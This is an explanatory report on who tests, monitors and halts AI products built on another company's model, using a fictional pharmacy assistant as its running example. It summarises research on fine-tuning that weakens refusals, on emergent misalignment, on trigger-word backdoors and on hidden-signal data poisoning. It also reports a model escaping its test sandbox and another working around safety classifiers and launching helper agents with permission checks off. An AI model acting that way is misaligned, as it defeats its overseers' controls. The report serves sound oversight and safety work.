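# Who must test, monitor and halt AI products built on another company's model

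## Who stands between a frontier model and the person using it?

A frontier model is an AI model close to the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models. Many more build products on them, such as coding tools, customer-service agents, and assistants for lawyers and doctors. These companies usually don't have a copy of the model. Their software sends each question over the internet to a computer that runs the model, through a connection called an API (application programming interface), and the answer comes back the same way. The question may also pass through other companies' systems before it reaches the model.

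When an AI product built on another company's model gives a patient dangerous advice or helps somebody write malware, several companies had a chance to prevent it. They could have tested for the ability beforehand, watched for its misuse, or cut it off. Laws, contracts and researchers assign these jobs to different companies, and it is hard to see why without knowing what each company can technically do.

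### The companies in the line

The base-model provider trains the underlying model and usually controls its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A host is a cloud company that runs another company's model on its own servers and sells access to it. A reseller sells access to a model it neither trained nor runs. A router, or gateway, passes each request to one of several models. Hosts, resellers and routers are intermediaries.

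It is hard to tell from an invoice which of these a company is. Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft's cloud and pay on their Microsoft bill. But Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists Anthropic as the operator in both hosting options, even the one that runs on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft is a reseller of Claude. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude in two ways. Its comparison of the two lists Anthropic as the operator of one and AWS as the operator of the other, Bedrock, so two customers who buy Claude from Amazon may have different companies running it. Google trains its own Gemini models, and its cloud also offers Claude and models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

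A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on its own data, often through a service run by the base-model provider, in which case the fine-tuner never handles the weights. Google Cloud describes the result as a new model that combines newly learned parameters with the original. Google Cloud made this kind of tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start from May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot create new tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

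Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that once a customer has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the supplier's share of its behaviour from the customer's. They contrast this with ordinary components, where a court can ask whether the fault lay in the part or in how it was built in, because the part is still recognisable inside the product. Their claim is probably too strong where the provider still has the original model, since it can put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers. But somebody has to run that comparison, and the fine-tuner may not know that it is needed.

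The application developer makes the product, sometimes called a wrapper, by adding instructions, tools, data or an interface to someone else's model. The deployer uses the finished product in its own work or offers it to the public. The end user types the question. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add a recipient, who experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it. (They also use "deployer" for a company that adapts the model, while the EU's AI Act, like the definition above, means the organisation that puts the finished system to use.)

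### One question from a pharmacy

Suppose a small firm sells pharmacies an assistant that answers questions about medicines. The firm is fictional, but every part of the arrangement is on sale today. The firm has used Provider A's tuning service to fine-tune that company's frontier model on a few thousand answers checked by pharmacists. It has written system instructions, which are sent to the model before every question. It has also connected a tool that looks up interactions in a medicines database and another that reads a customer's dispensing record. When Provider A turns a request away for lack of capacity, the firm's software sends it to a router, which passes it to a model made by a second company, Provider B. That model has not been trained on the checked answers.

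The firm is both fine-tuner and application developer. The pharmacies are deployers, and their staff are the end users. The person who takes the tablets home is the recipient.

A pharmacist types a question about whether a customer on warfarin can take ibuprofen, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. The pharmacy knows who is asking and, usually, which customer the question concerns. It decides which staff may log in, and it can keep its own record of the exchange. The firm receives the question along with the pharmacy's account details.

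The firm's server sends out much more than the pharmacist typed. It adds the system instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, a description of the two tools, and an access key (a secret code that shows which customer is calling and whom to bill). It may also add a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes one end user from another without revealing who they are. Google Cloud made these identifiers generally available for Gemini on 11 November 2026, intending them for resellers and applications that serve many customers. Without a safety identifier, every pharmacist's request appears to Provider A to come from the same customer, the firm.

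Provider A receives all of this text. It can pass the text through classifiers, smaller programs that score it for signs of misuse, and it can refuse the request, store it, or run the model on it. It can also update the model or its safeguards between questions. It cannot open the dispensing record. When the fine-tuned model needs the record, it produces a structured request, which the firm's software can carry out or refuse. If the software carries it out, it sends the result back to Provider A as a second call. Dries Buytaert (2026) makes the same point about a coding assistant in *Responsibility follows control*. The model can generate a database command, but the permissions allowed by the product's builders and the database determine whether the command runs.

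Some tools are an exception, because the company running the model operates them on its own servers. The same model can come with different tools depending on where the firm bought it. In July 2026, OpenAI's guide to using its models on Bedrock listed web search as available there, but not hosted file search, the shell tool or computer use, all of which OpenAI offers to direct customers.

The model's answer then goes back to the firm, which can check, edit, record or withhold it before the pharmacist sees anything.

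When the same question comes in at a busy hour, the firm sends the whole package to the router instead. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how one large router does this. For each request, the router compares the companies that offer the chosen model on price, speed and reliability, picks one at random with the odds weighted towards the best, and tries another if the first attempt fails. A developer can also list several models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, and let the router send each request to whichever is fastest at that moment. The developer can restrict the router by naming the companies it may use or by forbidding substitutes. By default, it may choose companies that store the data they receive.

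OpenRouter keeps no prompts or responses unless the customer opts in or the content is flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Each provider it routes to follows its own retention policy. The customer can use a key from OpenRouter or bring its own, and may pass the service on to other customers. When the key comes from the router, the router is Provider B's direct customer, and Provider B may never learn that the pharmacy firm exists.

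The system instructions and tools have moved to Provider B, but the fine-tuning remains with Provider A. A model that was not trained on the pharmacists' corrections now answers the warfarin question. The pharmacist doesn't notice the change because the answer appears under the same name and in the same window.

### Who controls what

If the firm had bought Provider A's model through a host, the text would go to the host. OpenAI states that AWS shares no request or response content with it from OpenAI's models on Bedrock under the default or strictest retention setting. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic that its classifiers flag on most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, for automated checks. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. None of the retained text goes to the model's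 maker. Some customers have exemptions. A separate setting lets AWS share data with model providers, and certain models require it.

When customers buy Claude through Microsoft, by contrast, Anthropic itself reviews flagged content. In the version that runs on Microsoft's machines, that content stays on those machines, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems. A model's maker may therefore read flagged traffic from one cloud but not from another.

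The table shows the usual position under four arrangements. The last column assumes the developer runs a published model on its own machines.

| | Bought from the base-model provider | Run by a host | Sent through a router | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Base-model provider | Base-model provider owns them; host holds a working copy | Maker of whichever model the router picks | Anyone who downloads a copy |
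| Running of the model | Base-model provider | Host | The company the router picks | Application developer |
| System instructions | Application developer writes them; provider can read them | Application developer writes them; host receives them | Application developer writes them; router and model operator receive them | Application developer |
| Tools | Application developer, except tools the provider runs | Application developer, except tools the host runs | Application developer, except tools the model operator runs | Application developer |
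| Logs | Provider and application developer each keep their own | Host and application developer; provider only if the host shares | Application developer and model operator; router if the customer opts in | Application developer, if it keeps any |
| User's identity | Deployer and application developer | Deployer and application developer | Deployer and application developer | Deployer and application developer |
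| Access key | Base-model provider issues it | Host issues it | Router issues it, or developer brings its own | None needed |

The system instructions belong to the application developer in every column, but with a hosted model they arrive with each request, so the company that runs the model also receives them. The log row shows who can keep records, though they may not do so. Anthropic advises customers who buy Claude through Microsoft to keep a log of their own activity covering at least the last 30 days.

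The application developer appears in nearly every row, but it may have less power than that suggests. Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that small companies selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk that reaches them. The pharmacy firm, for example, controls its instructions completely, but that control helps little if Provider A's model has a flaw that no instruction corrects.

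### When the weights are public

A base-model provider loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model without a key, and fine-tuning no longer requires the provider's service or consent. Buytaert, who favours open weights, concedes that the provider cannot withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the model, or make sure that its safeguards stay in place. The provider exercises most of its control before release, when it decides how to train the model, what to test and whether to publish it.

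Other companies can take on some of the control that the provider gives up. A repository such as Hugging Face, which distributes published models, decides what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on the files and whether it restricts downloads. A firm that does not want to own the hardware can use a hosting company, which can keep logs and refuse service much as it would for a closed model. The host may monitor an open model less closely, however. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from the 30-day retention of flagged traffic that it applies to OpenAI's closed models.

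Copies of a published model may also differ. Companies that serve the model can store its weights at lower precision to save memory, and OpenRouter lets developers filter by precision. Test results for one copy may not hold exactly for another.

If Provider B had published its model's weights, the pharmacy firm could drop the router and run its own copy of the model during busy hours. No outside company would then see the warfarin question or be able to switch that copy off.

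### Testing, monitoring and halting

Testing takes two forms. A capability evaluation tests for the most dangerous things a model can do, largely without regard to any one product. A product test examines the finished product, with its instructions, tools and safeguards, in its intended use. Monitoring means watching how people use a capability, either live or from records afterwards. A halt is any act that stops people using a capability, from blocking one user to withdrawing a model.

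These duties depend on different rows of the table, so a company well placed for one may be unable to perform another. Provider A can examine its model before release more thoroughly than any customer can, but it cannot discover that the pharmacy assistant sometimes reads the wrong customer's record, because that failure arises only after the firm connects the tool. Wang and colleagues argue that this limit is unavoidable because evaluating the model alone leaves out the users, institutions and tasks that shape the harm.

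OpenAI trained the model it offers on Bedrock, but AWS holds the traffic and can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't answer its questions. A router can stop forwarding a customer's requests immediately, but it can't review past requests unless it stored them. The pharmacy firm can switch its assistant off in minutes and knows which pharmacy sent which question, but it lacks the specialists and the unrestricted version of the model needed for a serious capability evaluation. If Provider A withdraws the fine-tuned model, Provider B's model will keep answering.

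Buytaert would place each obligation on whoever controls the relevant choice, as with drink-driving, where American states set alcohol limits for drivers and also license the bars that serve them. The comparison fits AI imperfectly because a bartender can see that a customer is drunk, while knowledge in an AI supply chain is divided. Reed and colleagues write that the developer knows a model's failure modes but not how people will use it, and the user knows the use but may never hear of the failure modes. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that coherent accountability requires the same party to have knowledge and control at the same time. The pharmacy firm, for example, decides what its tools may do without knowing everything Provider A found in testing.

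One remedy is for developers and deployers to share what they know. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, called for developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and for deployers to report back on modifications and actual effects. That is workable between Provider A and the pharmacy firm, which have a contract and can contact each other. It is less workable for Provider B, which can contact only the router.

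## What can each party test, and when do earlier tests stop being valid?

A test result applies to one version of a model, with one set of instructions and tools, answering one set of questions. Provider A tests its model before the pharmacy firm has written any instructions, and the firm tests its assistant without access to the model's weights. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose that an organisation should take on the risk assessments that it has the information and ability to do usefully, or that it can do substantially better than others in the chain.

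Under that rule, the provider tests for dangerous capabilities, and the firm and the pharmacies test the product. The rule is harder to apply to the fine-tuned model, because Provider A holds it but the firm chose what to train it on.

### What the provider can test

Providers publish test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, which blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released on 9 November.

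Safeguards interfere with capability evaluations, because when a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester doesn't learn whether it could. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on Mythos 5.1, and some on a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

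Anthropic also reviewed the training for tasks where the model had learned to cheat or lie for a reward, and analysed the model's internal activity. Customers of a closed model can't do either, but outside testers can do part of this work if the provider gives them access. METR, an independent evaluation group, tested how far the model could speed up AI research. Another partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment used for testing, and read files outside it.

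The card also covers tests of a finished product, Anthropic's own chat service, claude.ai. Safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. A company that connects through the API writes its own system prompt, so its users don't get those updates.

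NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, pointed out this gap in its review of the July system card for Claude Opus 5. Safety results were consistently better with the claude.ai instructions than without them, and Anthropic recommends that developers add comparable safeguards. A developer who reads only the claude.ai figures will probably think its product is safer than it is.

### What the firm and the pharmacies can test

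The September card includes results on two healthcare benchmarks. These may help the pharmacy firm choose a model, but the firm itself has to test the record lookup, using its own tools. It also needs to test with questions as pharmacists type them, with abbreviations, local brand names and much of the context missing.

The firm and the pharmacies also know how serious each mistake is. If the assistant wrongly warns that two medicines clash, the pharmacist may lose five minutes on a call to the doctor. If it misses the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, the customer may bleed. A benchmark that counts the two mistakes equally is a poor guide for choosing a model.

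Rare errors take a lot of testing to find. If the firm asks 300 representative questions and sees no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions with no dangerous answers, and a pharmacist has to mark the answers.

Some customers test a model before it goes on general sale. Anthropic, for example, gave a group of customers early access to Fable 5 and they ran their own tests. Most developers start later and know less about the model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that a company modifying someone else's model may weaken the model's safeguards without noticing, because it knows only part of how the model was made. They also think the original developer is unlikely to be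 able to predict every modification.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a customer could do this damage by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat once on each of two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. They gave the models harmful requests before and after training, with the same system prompt, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

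Training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 23.9%. The models complied with requests about malware and fraud more often than with some other kinds of harmful request. Larger learning rates (bigger adjustments to the weights at each step) generally increased the rate of harmful answers further.

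Those models are long out of date, but *SafeTune* (2026) reports that researchers have since reproduced the effect across several families of open-weight models. One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the weights, which training for another task overwrites. *SafeTune* also cites evidence that safety and ability are too entangled for the explanation to be that simple. Very little data may be enough to cause the effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety, far fewer than the few thousand the pharmacy firm used.

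People can also fine-tune a model on purpose to remove its safeguards, often cheaply.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In February 2025 researchers reported a stranger effect, which a test of refusals would probably miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the version later published in Nature, reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The model also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting that a bored user try expired medicines. The original model gave no such answers.

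The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They trained some other copies on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with requests that openly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither group showed similar behaviour, so the researchers suspect the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers. The misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

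Researchers dispute how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also criticise the original researchers for basing the 20% rate on eight questions picked to show interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another study of open models, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), put the rate well under 1%.

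*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small features of the data could change the result. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

The subject of the training data also makes a large difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on the study's main test. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models that researchers tuned on medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside those subjects.

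The pharmacy firm is training on correct answers, so this evidence is less alarming in its case. A few mistakes in its data would probably not cause the wider misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which that misbehaviour appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure.

Studies of models trained on ordinary medical material are closer to the firm's case, and most found that the training made models less safe. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a medically fine-tuned copy. The copy did worse on every safety measure. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety over several turns of conversation, found that safety scores also fell after medical fine-tuning, from 5.60 to 4.50 for a smaller model and from 6.40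 to 4.85 for a larger one.

Still, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical tuning had improved safety in one model family, UltraMedical, and worsened it in three others. The paper concludes that safe medical tuning is possible but takes deliberate design. All of these are open models, most far smaller than a frontier model, so the size of the effect on Provider A's model is unknown until somebody measures it.

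Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with incoherent text, which automated graders judge unreliably. Their conclusions about a model could change with the benchmark or the grader. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends comparing the tuned model with the original and with a control tuned on matched harmless data. Without the original for comparison, a tester may blame the tuning for a fault that was already there.

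### What fine-tuning services check, and what they miss

A fine-tuning service can inspect the customer's data before training and the finished model afterwards. OpenAI was already screening data in 2023. Qi and colleagues tried several tools on 100 openly harmful examples, and OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so screening could already have been much better.

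A filter for harmful content won't catch a problem that comes from harmless content. Alpaca would pass, and so would the pharmacists' answers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with training data that looked even more innocent. The researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the rest became misaligned too. A firm that generates training examples with another model should therefore check that model's behaviour as well as the examples. Data screening also raises a privacy concern, because the service has to inspect material that may include patients' details.

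Testing the finished model catches more, but it can still miss faults. A set of harmful requests would reveal the weakened refusals that Qi and colleagues found, but a model like Betley's could pass because it still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the question. A tester who doesn't know the word is unlikely to find the fault. Provider A also can't learn from a general safety test whether the tuned model gives the wrong dose for a child.

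Services can also intervene during training. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training earlier. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, they found a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that had learned at least 90% of the task and wasn't misaligned. They found no such checkpoint when they trained on reckless medical advice. Betley and colleagues had earlier looked at checkpoints of a different model and doubted that stopping early would work.

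A customer can try this only if the service provides checkpoints, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that closed services such as OpenAI's do not. With GPT-4o, they instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. Running that check requires access to the model's internals, which the provider has.

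Provider A is therefore better placed than the firm to compare the two models for general safety, and it can do so for every tuning job it sells. Under EU guidance, a fine-tuner generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and tuning on a few thousand answers uses far less.

### New tools, new instructions and longer runs

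A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques applied after training, including fine-tuning and added software. Most of them improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A capability evaluation of the bare model may therefore understate what a product using these techniques can do. Some providers allow for this by testing models with added tools and leaving a safety margin in their assessments.

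A medicines database won't make the pharmacy assistant much better at hacking, but each tool adds new ways to fail. One is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in the data it reads. Someone might plant such instructions in the notes field of a dispensing record. Anthropic tests resistance to prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. These tests don't cover the firm's record reader, so the firm has to plant instructions in records itself and check whether the assistant follows them.

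The wording of the system instructions also matters. When it judges the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to state things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do. If the firm tells its assistant to reassure customers about a product, it should check what the assistant will now claim. Betley's insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when told to reply in JSON, a format that software often uses to exchange data. A firm that tests its tuned model only in ordinary prose could therefore miss a fault that appears when the model calls a tool.

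The same error rate poses more risk when the assistant runs longer without supervision. Suppose it makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 steps. A pharmacist who reads every answer will catch many of these mistakes. Now suppose the firm lets the assistant review repeat prescriptions overnight, in runs of 500 steps, with nobody reading its answers as it works. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

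Some failures are too rare for a developer to find before release. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with permission checks turned off, in attempts to finish the user's task. This happened in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a test of 300 outputs would most likely show no such cases.

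### When the provider changes the model

A newer model can be better overall and still be worse at something the firm depends on. Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 on most capability tests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When it couldn't look up the answers to factual questions, it also declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A general chat service might welcome that change, but a pharmacy might prefer the older model because it gives fewer wrong answers.

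The firm can anticipate this kind of change because the new model has a new name. Fable 5.2 went on sale as claude-fable-5-2, and TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Anthropic will retire it no earlier than 9 November 2027. A firm that requests a model by its exact version knows roughly how long it has before it must test a replacement.

The safeguards around a model can change while its exact version name stays the same. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's usefulness for work on building frontier AI models. According to a passage of the original system card that a reader copied to Hacker News, users would not see this safeguard operating. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a safeguard that hands such requests to an Opus model instead. A safeguard that affects pharmacies could change in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz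 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a very broad range of biology questions to Fable 5 went to the older Opus 4.8. A medicines assistant built on Fable 5 might have passed its tests on one model and then answered some users with another.

Williams and colleagues recommend that providers label versions clearly, suggest tests for modified models, and warn customers whose changes seem to have increased the risk. The firm can protect itself a little by asking the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Fifty questions would show a large change quickly, but even if all 50 answers are good, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

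### A test plan for the pharmacy assistant

The plan below assumes that the assistant only advises, and that a pharmacist makes every decision.

| Test | Who runs it | Access needed | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Provider A and Provider B, each on its own model, with outside evaluators | Model without safeguards, training data, internals | Provider trains a new model, or new tools go beyond those it tested with |
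| General safety before and after fine-tuning | Provider A; firm repeats a smaller version | Original model, tuned model and a harmlessly tuned control; checkpoints if available | Data, training settings or underlying model change |
| Medicine questions, including contradictory facts and several turns of conversation | Firm, with pharmacists marking the answers | Complete assistant with its real instructions | Model, tuning, instructions or medicines database changes |
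| Tool failures: wrong customer, missing record, planted instructions | Firm | Test copy of the system with invented patients | Firm adds a tool or changes a permission |
| Busy-hour fallback | Firm | Provider B's model through the router, with other substitutions turned off | Either model, the router settings or the instructions change |
| Fixed set of questions, every day | Firm | Ordinary API access | Any marked change leads to a full repeat of the medicine and tool tests |
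| Supervised trial in the shop | Each pharmacy, reporting to the firm | Live assistant, with a pharmacist checking every answer | New branch system, new group of staff or new use |

The general safety test is the most likely to be skipped. Provider A may assume that a healthcare customer will test its own tuned model, while the firm may assume that Provider A approved the model when it accepted the firm's data. The firm should ask Provider A in writing which tests it ran on the tuned model and how the scores compare with the original's. If Provider A won't say, the firm can still send a few hundred harmful and ordinary questions to both models through the API, some in prose and some in the format its tools use.

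The fallback, Provider B's untuned model, needs its own test. If it misses interactions that the tuned model catches, the firm may do better to show an error message at busy times than to use the fallback.

Staff at each pharmacy should begin by writing down their own answer before they see the assistant's. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the pharmacist caught a mistake or agreed with it. If the firm later wants the assistant to approve repeat prescriptions overnight, the pharmacy trial won't cover that use, because a pharmacist read the assistant's answers in every test so far. The firm would have to test whole overnight runs on invented records, count the harmful decisions that nobody stopped, and ask Provider A whether its evaluations covered unattended work of that length.

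## Who can see misuse when requests pass through several companies?

Testing can show how a product responds to harmful requests, but someone still has to notice when people send them. Suppose someone who wants to poison a relative steals a password for the pharmacy assistant. Over two weeks, they ask about maximum doses, medicines that slow the heart, and drugs that a routine blood test would miss. A pharmacist might have a good reason to ask any of these questions, but together they should raise suspicion, especially when they are sent at two in the morning from a shop that closes at six.

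Provider A receives the full text of the questions but doesn't know when the pharmacy closes. The pharmacy knows its opening hours and whose password was used, but probably nobody there reads the questions. The firm in the middle could match the questions to the opening hours and the password's owner, if it keeps the right records and somebody looks at them.

### From a flagged message to a person

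Monitoring usually begins with classifiers, because no company could pay people to read everything. Provider A uses them to look for misuse that concerns it across all its customers, such as malware and weapons, and the pharmacy firm can add its own. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that classify messages according to a developer's written policy. The firm could use one to flag questions about whether a drug would show up after death, which a general filter might miss. It can also run the model on its own machines, so that patients' details don't go to yet another company.

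A classifier that scores one message at a time would still miss the poisoner. Someone has to store the messages and review them as a series, and each company has records of a different part of what happened.

| | Can see | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | All text sent to its model, including the firm's instructions and tool results; the firm's key | Which pharmacist is asking; what the firm does with the answer; anything sent to Provider B |
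| Host, if the firm uses one | The same text; the firm's cloud account | The firm's activity anywhere else |
| Router | Which models a customer tries; the text as it passes through | Earlier text, unless it stored it; the people behind the firm's account |
| Pharmacy firm | Every question and final answer; the pharmacy's account; what the tools did | The same person's activity in other products; attacks that providers have seen on other customers |
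| Pharmacy | Staff logins, the rota and usually the customer concerned | The firm's instructions; similar behaviour at other pharmacies |

A human reviewer then has to decide whether a flag indicates misuse. A reviewer at Provider A who opens the question about heart medicines also sees from the firm's system instructions that the users are pharmacists. The reviewer could reasonably close the case, but in this instance that would be a mistake. A reviewer at the firm could see that the same account had asked 30 such questions, all at night.

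Reviewers also try to link accounts, since a banned user may come back under another name. Payment details, network addresses and repeated wording can all show that two accounts belong to the same person. But every request from the assistant reaches Provider A from the firm's server and goes on the firm's bill, so Provider A can compare only the wording. The firm can also see the addresses. A router may be able to see that a customer sent a request to one company's model, was refused, and sent it to another company's model a minute later, which no single model provider can see.

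Investigators have to combine these pieces. Provider A asks the firm whose account it was, the firm asks the pharmacy, and the pharmacy checks the rota and finds nobody was on shift. Any of them may be slow, worry about privacy law or not answer. If the questions had gone to Provider B, its investigators would have to start with the router.

### What the hosts pass on

A cloud host can hold evidence of misuse that the base-model provider never receives. Suppose a criminal uses Claude to write malware and spreads the work over three accounts, one bought from Anthropic, one through Microsoft and one on Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform. Anthropic can compare the first two because it reviews flagged content from Microsoft's customers as well as its own. It would ordinarily learn nothing about the third, because AWS doesn't share that text, and AWS can't see the other two accounts.

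OpenAI's models on Bedrock raise the same problem. OpenAI may know a great deal about how a group of attackers works but be unable, under AWS's default setting, to look for that group among AWS's customers. AWS has the flagged traffic but may not know what to look for.

Google both hosts Gemini and provides the base model, so one company has the logs and the knowledge of the model. When Google's cloud runs another company's model, these are again divided between two companies. A firm that buys Claude through Google's cloud should ask who reads flagged text and whether any of it reaches Anthropic, because the arrangement for Gemini may not apply to Claude.

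Some customers want this separation. A bank may already trust AWS with its records and not want another company reading them. The host and the base-model provider could still share less than the full text, such as a description of an attack or the payment details of a banned account. Companies already cooperate in this way against child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, argues that the work needs coordination across many organisations. OpenAI reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. A clearing house can notice that reports from two companies concern the same person, which neither company could do alone.

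### When nobody keeps the text

Under a zero-retention agreement, the company running the model deletes the text of each request and answer as soon as it has replied. Hospitals, banks and law firms have reason to want one because they handle confidential information. Classifiers can still score the text while the model is processing it, and the company can block a request immediately.

Misuse is harder to detect and investigate when a provider doesn't keep the requests it receives. If Provider A deleted each of the poisoner's questions before the next one arrived, it could never look at them as a series. If a classifier flagged a question, no reviewer could read it to check whether the classifier was right. Innocent customers would suffer too, because a pharmacist whose account was wrongly suspended couldn't ask Provider A to review what they had typed. And if a provider learned of a new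 method of attack, it couldn't search last month's traffic to see who had already used it.

A company can keep part of the record instead. AWS stores only flagged traffic from most OpenAI models, which protects ordinary conversations but would not preserve the poisoner's questions if the classifier had flagged none of them. A company could also keep scores and identifiers without the text, much as Anthropic receives them from Microsoft's machines. Forty slightly suspicious scores from one pharmacy might be enough for Provider A to call the firm. The customer can also keep its own log, which works well against a stolen password but poorly when the customer is the one misusing the model.

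Even logs kept under ordinary retention are eventually deleted. An investigator who hears about the poisoning on day 40 can't consult a log that AWS clears after 30 days, and may have only the firm's own records.

AWS's decision to keep all Fable traffic, rather than only what its classifiers flag, suggests that hosts will accept less privacy for more dangerous models. Monitoring still has gaps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI said publicly in November 2026 that it monitors its models in most internal and external uses, so it may not monitor some customers' use.

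### One key and 100,000 users

Suppose a router serves 100,000 people through a single API key, and three of them are using the model to write malware. The provider sees one customer. It can refuse harmful requests, but the three can reword them and try again for as long as the key works. The provider can shut them out only by blocking the key, which also cuts off the other 99,997 people.

The shared key also makes the three harder to find. Suppose everyone sends 20 requests a day, and the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. If everything the three send is harmful, the classifier flags 54 of their 60 requests, along with about 2,000 harmless requests from other people. All these flags appear under the same customer, and only about one in 38 is for a harmful request.

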